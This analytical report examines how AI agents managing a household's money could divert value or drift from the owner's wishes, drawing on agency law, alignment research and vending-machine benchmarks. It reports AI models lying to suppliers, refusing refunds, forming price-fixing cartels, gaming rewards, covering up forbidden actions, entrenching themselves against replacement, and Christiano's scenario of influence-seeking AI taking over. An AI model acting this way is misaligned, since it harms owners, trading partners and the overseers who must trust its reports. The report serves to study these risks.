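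The household's manager might find a small business for sale at $100,000 below its value, pass the opportunity to the developer's own investment fund, and buy an ordinary bond for the household. The business would not appear in the household's records. It is also hard to say whose opportunity it was when many households use the same manager. The Peronnet company was the obvious party to build its own warehouse, but if a million households with similar mandates use one system, none of them has a special claim to a bargain the system finds. The developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that its own fund would have found the business anyway.

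Information about the owner is valuable too. Kolt (2026), in the law article *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that uses a person's confidential information to produce personalised marketing or to train new models that the person never asked for. An affiliate of the manager that knows the household will sell $200,000 of a thinly traded bond next week could sell the same bond first, at a better price.

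Even small fees can add up, especially when the manager hires others who hire others. Suppose the household needs legal and tax work that a competent provider would do for $10,000. The manager hires one AI agent, which hires a second, which hires a third to do the work. If the third agent adds 10% to the cost of the work, and the other two each add 10% to what they pay, the household pays $13,310. Every invoice is genuine, and the first two agents can each point to the invoice they paid.

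A kickback is a payment to the manager's side from whoever wins the owner's business. It differs from an ordinary commission only in being secret. An insurer might pay the developer $500 for every policy that the developer's managers buy, and recover the money through the premium. The household would see a real policy from a real insurer at a plausible price.

A manager with many clients can also favour one over another even though both pay market prices. Suppose it buys $100,000 of a bond in the morning and the same quantity in the afternoon, when the price has risen by 1%. If it waits until evening to allocate the purchases, it can give the morning one to a client with $100 million and the afternoon one to the household. The household then pays $500 more than if the manager had split both purchases evenly, and twenty such decisions a year would cost it $10,000. The developer gains only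 indirectly, by keeping a client who pays larger fees.

### Risks and the cost of leaving

Owners can also lose value when they bear risks whose gains go to someone else. Flambo, a French company that controlled the Belgian company Barro, tried to pledge all of Barro as security for its own debts. Flambo would have kept any profit from the borrowed money, but if it had failed, its lenders could have taken Barro, including the minority shareholders' part. Those shareholders also accused Flambo of withdrawing a substantial sum from Barro without repaying it. A Belgian court barred further transfers without its review but ordered no compensation for the earlier ones. The court reasoned that a subsidiary may support its parent if the subsidiary is not in danger of bankruptcy. By that standard, the household would have no complaint, because losing 1% a year would never bring it close to bankruptcy.

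A share in the profits can have a similar effect. Suppose the manager's side receives 20% of any yearly gain and bears none of any loss, and the manager makes a bet that is equally likely to win or lose $100,000. The bet earns nothing on average, but the manager's side collects $20,000 half the time, or $10,000 on average. The household loses $10,000 on average, because it keeps only $80,000 of a win and bears the full $100,000 of a loss. In agreeing to the fee, the household did not agree to bets that make sense only because of it. Kolt lists profit sharing among the traditional ways of giving an agent a reason to serve its principal, and it does reward a manager for finding good investments, but it also rewards a manager for finding volatile ones.

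An owner who discovers any of this can change managers, which limits how much a manager can take as long as changing is cheap. Suppose the manager takes $10,000 a year and changing would cost the household $40,000 in taxes, penalties and lost time. The household would need four years to recover that cost. If changing cost $100,000, it would need ten years, and might sensibly keep the manager despite knowing about the losses.

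Company directors can protect their positions by fighting takeovers that would replace them. Johnson and colleagues do not count this as tunnelling, since it does not move resources to a controlling shareholder, but they note that American courts treat most takeover defences as legitimate business decisions. An AI manager could make itself hard to replace without a fight. It could put a household's money into loans that nobody will buy before they mature, sign service contracts with high exit charges, and keep tax records in a form that other systems cannot easily read. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Long loans often pay more, and a manager that has worked for a household for ten years knows things that a new one would have to learn.

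### Who gains when the manager is an AI

In the cases from France, Italy and Belgium, it was easy to see who stood to gain. The Peronnet family, for example, owned the warehouse company. An AI manager has no family and usually no bank account, but the $10,000 still goes somewhere, possibly to the developer, other clients, other AI agents, or some purpose of the system's own. Some legal scholars have nonetheless concluded from differences like the lack of a bank account that computers are more trustworthy than people. Kolt quotes one who wrote decades ago that "they do not embezzle".

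The developer is the most obvious candidate, since it wants revenue and influences how the manager behaves. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, treats this influence as the main difficulty in applying agency law to AI. Agency law covers cases in which one party acts for another, and it presumes that the agent is human. An AI agent nominally acts for its user, but the company that designed, built and marketed it keeps a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what it does. Lee calls such companies shadow principals. When the household's manager chooses a broker, the household's one page of instructions competes with everything the developer put into the system, most of which the household has never seen. Lee argues that agency law has no adequate tools for a party in the developer's position, and that the developer's presence undermines the law's aims.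 She would adapt the existing tools rather than abandon them.

Other papers count more parties. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platform providers and advertisers "shadow principals". *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on American agency law, adds companies that host models and companies that build applications on them. It concludes that an AI agent has no single principal and cannot fulfil the duty of loyalty.

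A developer's influence over its AI manager does not in itself harm the household. The developer might, for example, train the manager to refuse suspicious transfers. Human advisers at a bank also have divided loyalties, because their employer wants to sell its own funds. However, the bank has to tell its advisers what it wants through sales targets or bonus rules, which an unhappy employee can show to a regulator. A developer can produce the same behaviour through training, without an instruction that anybody could leak. Lee is right that this puts the developer in an unusual position, but her argument establishes only that it has the opportunity to take value.

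Other clients can gain in the way the bond purchases illustrated. Trades between copies of the manager are a less obvious case. If two households use copies of one system and the copies trade with each other, a price that is bad for one household is good for the other, so gains and losses should roughly even out over many trades. They will not if the copies consistently favour one household, or if the other side of the trade is the developer's own account. The household can also lose to agents that its manager hires. Kolt warns that agents an AI agent recruits may collude with one another, and asks whether they should report only to that agent or also to the human.

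Finally, the system may have aims of its own. It might route money toward computing capacity that copies of itself could use, or toward companies whose work it wants to succeed. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue their own interests, and regards this as a real difference from human agents, for whom self-interest is the main source of trouble. Kolt adds that the most advanced agents come from for-profit companies and, even if they are not serving themselves, do not by default show their users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of an agent.

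### What "self-dealing" requires of an AI

Accusing an AI manager of self-dealing requires more than a loss and a beneficiary. Somebody gains from every bad trade, including honest mistakes. The manager's choices must depend on who gains, and in principle a tester could check this. Give the manager two quotes for the same bond, one from the developer's broker and one from a stranger, and then swap the names and leave the prices alone. A manager that takes the developer's quote both times, although it was the worse one in one of the two trials, is favouring the developer. A manager that always takes whichever quote it reads first has a defect but no favourite. (Such a defect would still be worth money to whoever decides the order of the quotes.)

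An AI manager can divert value without being conscious, feeling greed or understanding that it is doing wrong. For the manager itself to gain, it must have an aim beyond its assigned task, one that lasts from task to task and that money or computing capacity would help it achieve. It also needs somewhere to keep what it takes. This would be difficult for a system that remembers nothing between sessions and controls no account, though copies with the same aim might benefit from what each leaves for the others.

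None of these assumptions is needed if the developer has a conflict of interest. Suppose the developer owns a broker, earns a commission on every trade through it, and also trains the system that chooses the household's broker. The conflict exists even if the system has no aims at all and does exactly what it was trained to do. A perfectly obedient system could still fail the household, because it might be obeying the developer.

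The developer also has reasons to behave well. If a million households each lost $10,000 a year, the developer's side would gain $10 billion, but the same pattern would appear in every account, and one honest engineer could expose the whole scheme. A crooked human adviser with thirty clients risks much less. A deliberate scheme at a large, well-known company is therefore less likely than the potential gain suggests.

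This protection is weaker when nobody intends to cheat. The developer might try two versions of its manager on different customers and keep the one that brings in more revenue. If that version trades slightly too often, or sends slightly too many trades to the developer's broker, customers pay for it, even though no one at the company chose to cheat them or asked why the version earned more.

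## How a manager that means well can drift

Suppose the developer owns no broker or fund and has trained its AI manager only to serve its users. Nobody on the manager's side would gain from a bad trade, but the household could still lose $10,000 a year, because the manager may pursue something slightly different from what the household wants.

### Rewards for what the owner can measure

Paying for results can solve the problem of hidden action when only one result matters. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of an employer who cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. The mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if not, and hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for finding gold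 gives the miner a reason, and the employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

Most jobs have several results, and some are much easier to measure than others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) repeats the economists' example of a teacher. If pay depends on test scores, the teacher spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the pupils better.

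The household's manager might divide 100 units of effort a year between raising the reported return and making the assets resilient, so that the household could get through a crisis without selling at very low prices. Suppose a units of effort on return are worth $1,000 × √a to the household, and b units on resilience are worth $1,000 × √b, so each extra unit on either adds less than the one before. A manager that gives both equal weight spends 50 units on each, which makes each worth $7,071, for a total of $14,142.

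Now suppose the developer's training has made the manager weigh reported return w times as heavily as resilience. The manager maximises w√a + √b, and the best split for it is

a / b = w²

If w is 3, the manager spends 90 units on return and 10 on resilience. The work on return is now worth $9,487, and the household's report shows an improvement of $2,416. The work on resilience is worth only $3,162, a loss of $3,909 that the household will not see until a crisis comes. Overall, the household is $1,493 a year worse off.

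This manager never shirks and always gives some weight to resilience. Designing AI agents not to be lazy, which Hadfield and Koh suggest might be possible, would not help here, because even a manager that made unlimited effort would have to choose between high returns and resilience. For example, money lent to a private company for ten years at a high rate of interest is not available in an emergency.

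For an AI system, the reward used in training takes the place of pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to score highly by circling around the targets, and never finished the race. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely do unintended things to score well, such as writing the answers to test cases directly into a program and downplaying problems. An AI manager rewarded in training for reported returns might learn to prefer assets whose value it estimates itself.

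The obvious remedy is to weaken the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes not reward an easily measured result if they can't also reward other important ones. In the example, setting w back to 1 recovers the full $14,142. But this works only if the manager already gives weight to resilience for some other reason, as a good teacher cares about pupils. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. A developer could reward its manager if households could pay their bills in the last recession, or were still satisfied ten years later. Such results are closer to what owners want, but they arrive slowly and there are few of them to learn from.

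### Gaps in the mandate

The household's mandate, like any contract, has gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why nobody can close them all. People cannot imagine every situation, cannot practically write down all those they can imagine, and cannot enforce terms that depend on facts no court could verify. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that designers of language models would have to translate complex human values into a reward, which would be hard even with a list of every situation.

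The household's mandate forbids borrowing. Its manager might still sign a ten-year contract to rent computing capacity for $60,000 a year, expecting to sublet it at a profit. No bank has lent anything, so the manager has kept to the wording of the mandate. But if the price of computing collapses, the household will still owe $60,000 a year. A human adviser would probably have understood why the household didn't want debts, and would have asked first.

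Human agents fill such gaps all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box moved across a room, under a contract that does not mention vases. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it. If they broke it, a court might make them pay for the damage, their employer might fire them, other people would criticise them, and they might feel guilty. The law and shared customs thus add unwritten terms to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

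That contrast is weaker than it was in 2018. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and Anthropic argues that developers mostly do not have to instil human-like behaviour. A current model would very likely avoid the vase, and might well question the computing contract. But an AI manager can know a custom without having a reason to follow it, since it has no career to lose and no money to pay damages. Contracts between AI systems may also be too new for any custom to exist.

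Customs also conflict. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody would care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that designers could build a community's norms into a machine once and for all. Households differ in the same way. One would sell the family farm to pay for a child's education and another would never sell it, so a manager that treated both as the average household would misjudge them.

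### Updates, sub-agents and precedents

If a household tests its manager carefully for a year, the results may not hold for later versions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, neither the company's tests before release nor its trials comparing versions on real users had caught the behaviour. Users noticed the flattery because it was blatant, but a household might not notice an update that made its manager slightly more likely to choose private loans.

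A new model given the same safety training as last year's model may not behave the same way. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical final training in good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on earlier.

Many small updates can change a manager a lot if they push in the same direction. Suppose the developer updates the manager four times a year, and each update changes the share of assets it puts into hard-to-sell investments by one percentage point. If the direction is random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift after ten years is √40, or about 6 percentage points. If all 40 updates push the same way, the shift is 40 points, or $400,000 of the household's $1 million. A consistent push toward hard-to-sell investments is plausible because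 they seldom show losses in a quarterly report, and a developer might keep whichever version its customers like. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This might let a developer spot such a trend early.

The agents that a manager hires can also cause it to drift. Rauba and colleagues explain why a supervising AI agent has less information than its sub-agents. Each sub-agent reads material and uses tools that the supervisor does not, and passes on only a report. The supervisor can't interpret the sub-agent's internal calculations, and the sub-agent's explanation of its reasoning may not match the real reasoning. Reading everything instead of a report would defeat much of the purpose of delegating, and the supervisor can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

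Rauba and colleagues focus mainly on sub-agents whose goals conflict with the supervisor's. They hold that private information does no harm if reports are truthful and goals fully agree. But it is hard for goals to agree fully when a sub-agent knows only its own task. Suppose the manager asks one which of five property funds will earn the most. The sub-agent reads 2,000 pages and truthfully names the best. It leaves out that the fund allows no withdrawals for seven years, because nobody told it that the household hopes to buy a house in three. A careful manager would have mentioned the house, so better instructions can prevent some of this. Rauba and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI supervisor can keep reading long after a human would have given up.

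A mandate can widen without anyone rewriting it. The household might approve a $10,000 loan to a friend's business, although its instructions did not mention private loans. The manager could reasonably infer that such loans are acceptable. If it treats each loan as a precedent for one 20% larger, the tenth increase brings the loan to about $62,000 and the twentieth to about $383,000. The household may never object, because each loan looks much like the one before, even though it would have refused the last one if the manager had proposed it first.

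Refusing more often can also discourage a manager from looking for new ideas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which separates the right to decide from the ability to decide in practice. In their model, an agent who expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to find things out. A human adviser whose clients reject every new idea stops looking for them, and an AI manager that learns from such rejections might do the same. A good manager is therefore useful partly because its mandate widens somewhat.

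### Advice that changes the owner's wishes

The manager talks to the household as well as investing for it. Suppose the household initially wants to spend $40,000 a year, mostly on travel. In its letters, the manager praises patience and shows how large the balance could become. After five years, the household spends $20,000 a year, takes pride in the growing balance and says it has never been happier with its manager.

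The household is missing $20,000 a year of what it originally wanted, but by its present wishes it has lost nothing, and a manager that had kept paying for travel would have served it badly. Measuring agency cost requires a standard of what is good for the owner. Here the manager has changed that standard, and accounting cannot determine whether to use the original or the new one.

Not every change of mind is harmful. People hire advisers partly to learn that they want the wrong things, and a household about to spend its way into poverty should listen. In *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes persuading people from helping them work out what is true. Only persuasion is easy to measure, so trial and error will improve a system's ability to persuade much faster than its ability to help.

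One possible test is whether the manager could have produced the opposite wish just as easily. If letters praising travel would have left the household equally content to spend $60,000, its contentment with $20,000 is poor evidence that it is better off. Another test is whether the household still endorses the change after being shown how the manager influenced it. Both tests are reasonable in principle, but the household would probably need an AI system to run them, and that system could influence the answer.

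### Selection among managers

Households can drift toward less candid managers even if no manager changes. Suppose two AI managers each start with half of all households. One reports bad news frankly and loses 10% of its clients a year, while the other is more soothing and loses 5%. If new clients divide between them in the same proportion as the clients who stay, the soothing manager has 63% of the market after ten years and 84% after thirty.

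Competition also favours managers that charge low fees, make few visible mistakes and keep their clients solvent. This selection benefits owners in anything they can judge, but otherwise it favours whatever attracts and keeps assets, which could include a reassuring manner or contracts that are expensive to leave. A developer that retrains its manager on data from satisfied customers would apply the same pressure through training.

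### Christiano's scenario

Christiano imagines measurable stand-ins and selection operating across a whole economy. In the first part of the scenario, AI gets better and better at achieving goals that people can measure quickly, and these goals gradually diverge from what people wanted. Companies increasingly raise profits by manipulating consumers and regulators. Police forces reduce reported crime by hiding their failures. People become richer on paper without gaining more effective control over resources.

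Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies, and some try to use the profits to change the world. Eventually they are "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact". The household might give $50,000 a year to local schools through its manager, and receive touching letters and figures that always improve, even though no child learns more. Checks on its investment returns would not reveal the loss, because those returns would be excellent.

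At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the economy grows more complex, that work becomes too hard for humans, and the AI systems that take it over pursue measurable goals of their own. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer for a time.

In the second part of the scenario, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, since good work would bring it more responsibility. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what its designers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might give them roughly the right goal before they were capable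 enough to benefit from seeking influence. Selecting the systems that seem nice could make the problem worse, because seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence.

An influence-seeking system would help people for as long as helping them was useful to it. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock might set off many failures at once, and humans would be unable to regain control. Before the shock, a household would find it hard to tell such a manager from one that means well. The manager might take nothing for years in order to be trusted with more, so a measured leak of zero would not reveal its aims.

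Christiano grants that any precise vision of catastrophe is unlikely to come true, and the economist Robin Hanson argues that the economics of agency does not support Christiano's. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that in the most likely dangerous scenarios, very few humans understand the most important domains. Finance would already be such a domain for many households with AI managers.

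### How far trained values carry over

A developer can't train its manager on every decision it will face over thirty years, so the manager's loyalty depends on whether values learned in one setting carry over to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason for optimism. This Anthropic study tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

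Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding good reasoning about ethics to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much training text lowered it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but training on them worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

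These results are encouraging for owners because they suggest that a developer could teach a manager why loyalty matters without listing every way to be disloyal. The improvements also lasted through further training aimed at making the models harmless. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged that. Blackmail is also an unusually obvious wrong, and a manager that would never blackmail anyone might still choose the more flattering of two defensible valuations.

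Other research at Anthropic suggests the same thing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers. But Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive later training on other tasks. A developer that trained a model to be honest and then trained it hard on investment returns would be relying on the honesty training to last.

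Some of the opposing evidence comes from the same company. Jack Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside AI models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

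The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that well-chosen training can carry over to new situations, but that the obvious training may not. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations unlike its training, however, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. An owner choosing a manager for the next thirty years would rely mostly on those future models.

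## How present AI agents treat other people's money

Several research groups have given current AI agents real or simulated money to manage. Many of the agents behaved badly, but mostly to make money for the owner at someone else's expense, for example by lying to a supplier to get a lower price. There is much less evidence about agents that cheat their owners, which are the greater danger to the household with $1 million.

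### Running a vending machine

The best-known tests come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies how AI agents run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers overcharge or try to change the terms of a deal, and even trusted suppliers can go out of business. The simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

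According to its instructions, the model works for a company called Vendings and Stuff, which will judge it "solely" on one easily measured result, its bank balance at the end of the year. In this report's terms, the company is the owner and the model is the manager.

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. Press reports sometimes confuse the two versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents that figure as its earnings in competition. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, it finished with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The two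 versions also differ in the conduct they can reveal, because a model can form a cartel with rivals only in the Arena.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged $8,018 working alone, compared with the previous record of $5,478. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model lied to a customer about processing a refund and deceived suppliers about its past purchases. The website Claude World adds that, when reviewing its year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, though it had also bought from competitors. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

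Its successors improved and then partly relapsed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 kept only one of these habits, price-fixing, and did it less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several of the others returned in Claude Fable 5. It invented a competing quote to get a better price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Over five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

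The most widely repeated figures on cartels come from business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, not from either version of Vending-Bench. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but Andon Labs found that this did not fully explain the difference.

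Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's account of Andon Labs' results. Over the six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty.

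GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous to customers than to rivals. Sizov (2026) reports that, in a vending simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. When Claude Opus 5 matched the cut, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management sent the same automatic reply to every message and never intervened.

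Newer models have different faults. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had just refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

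| Model | Average balance, alone | Conduct towards outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and about a refund; organised a cartel in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Lied to a supplier; proposed every cartel in its Arena games |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; took part in cartels in all six Arena games; paid almost no refunds |
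| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; never colluded |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

Models could succeed without cheating. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, and GPT-5.6 Sol won its Arena round despite paying far more in refunds than Opus 5. Its $655 comes to about $109 a game. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and earned less than Opus 5 when running a machine alone, but the lack of collusion can't explain the lower earnings, because a model running a machine alone has nobody to collude with.

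### What the models were told and what they knew

These results probably exaggerate how often the same models would cheat for an ordinary owner, because the instructions pushed them towards profit in terms that few households would write into a mandate. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) quotes the command to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, the Arena instructions for that model also threatened to shut down agents that earned too little.

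The models also often knew that no real person was losing money. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model treats the test as a game, its lies may be more like bluffing in poker than fraud.

However, the instructions in Vending-Bench describe a job, unlike poker, where all the players have agreed to a game that involves bluffing. A person whose employer told them to maximise profit would not normally conclude that they could lie about refunds, and not every model given much the same instructions drew that conclusion. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it looked for a way around that rule and considered proposing price-fixing with "plausible deniability".

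A manager that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real could also be wrong about whether they are. Most of a household's business might consist of messages between its manager and other AI agents, which look much the same in a simulation. If the manager mistook a real insurer for a simulated one, it might lie to the insurer and leave the household with an invalid policy.

Clearer instructions might prevent some of this. TechRepublic mentions another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which telling models not to coerce others reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. A household could tell its manager never to lie to a trading partner or agree on prices with a competitor. Such instructions work best against misconduct the household can foresee.

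### Why an owner might care about cheated outsiders

The models that cheated suppliers were trying to do what their owner had asked, so a household might be reassured, or at least not mind much. Honesty towards outsiders and loyalty to the owner are separate traits. A lawyer who bluffs in negotiations, for example, can be completely loyal to the client.

A household's manager will often trade with other households' managers. Suppose it trades $500,000 a year and moves prices by 1% in its household's favour by inventing quotes. The household gains $5,000, and its trading partners lose the same amount. If every manager lies equally well, these gains and losses roughly cancel, but everyone has to spend more on checking quotes. If some managers lie better than others, their households gain at the expense of the rest. A household can therefore lose money because of other managers' dishonesty even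 if its own manager is loyal.

The household may also have to pay if its manager is caught breaking the law. TechRepublic reports that in one run, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Suppose a cartel earns the household an extra $2,000 a year, with a 5% chance each year of a $100,000 fine. On average the household loses $3,000 a year, but it has a 60% chance of going ten years without a fine, and its manager would look better than an honest one throughout. Vending-Bench has no such fines, so its scores don't reflect this cost.

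A third reason for concern is that a willingness to cheat outsiders might extend to the owner. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids easily detected misconduct more than it avoids very harmful misconduct. If so, that would be bad for owners, because the leaks described earlier are very hard to detect. But the model might have refused insurance fraud simply because it is a well-known crime. A better test would offer the model several kinds of misconduct that are equally serious and familiar but differ in how easy they are to detect.

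### Tests with real money

Models have also wronged real people. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it, then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The testers cancelled the invoices at once, and none of the businesses earned anything.

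These victims were real, so the problem would remain even if models cheated only in what they took to be a game. But the instruction was again to make as much money as possible, and the misconduct was crude. People usually notice a bill for work they never ordered, whereas the household would see only a slightly worse price on a bond it owned.

The owner's loss in this experiment came from running the agents. Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 for the models' computing, almost eight times the roughly $360 that the agents spent on real-world transactions. Nobody hid this cost, so it was not a leak, but a household whose manager charged by the token would want to know how much of the work was useful.

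Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. This counts somewhat against the view, which Hadfield and Koh raise, that designers can build agents that do not shirk, but it doesn't refute it. The agents had no known dislike of work, and waiting may have seemed sensible to an agent that could think of nothing profitable to do. The result for the owner is the same whether an agent won't work or has run out of ideas.

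The agents lost money under stricter rules. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models devise businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each. The rules forbade unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money.

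The 15 businesses lost a total of $2,742, about 18% of the $15,000, and made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and Faisal notes that it refused to accept websites' terms of service. By the classification at the start of this report, most of the losses were probably honest error. A new business often spends money before it earns any, and 77 hours is too short to tell a bad investment from a slow one. A manager could also rank well by doing very little, so a household that judged its manager on three days of profit might pick the least active one.

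Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers longer trials with real customers, in which six language models ran seven vending machines for more than 500 people and made over $14,000 in total sales. The company monitors such agents for deception, power-seeking and attempts to scam customers. These trials are more realistic than a simulated year, but customers can judge a vending machine far more easily than a household can judge its manager.

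### Using clients' deposits

A different test, *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024) by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, put language models in charge of customers' money. The paper is named after Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after customers' deposits had gone to his trading firm. Each model played the chief executive of a financial company with debts to repay, and could use customers' assets to pay them.

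The models differed widely in how often they chose to misuse the money. Biancotti and colleagues then varied the chief executive's attitude to risk, the profit the company expected and the regulations it faced. A cautious chief executive or strict regulation made misuse less likely, and a larger expected profit made it more likely. Economic theory predicts all three effects, although their size differed between models.

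The models date from 2024, so the rates are little evidence of how current ones behave. The design is still useful because it separates the company from the customers whose money the company holds. A model that took the deposits wronged the customers to help its employer. The household is in the customers' position, since the developer built the manager and could be the company that benefits. The same act can therefore look like loyalty or betrayal, depending on whether the model treats the developer or the household as its principal.

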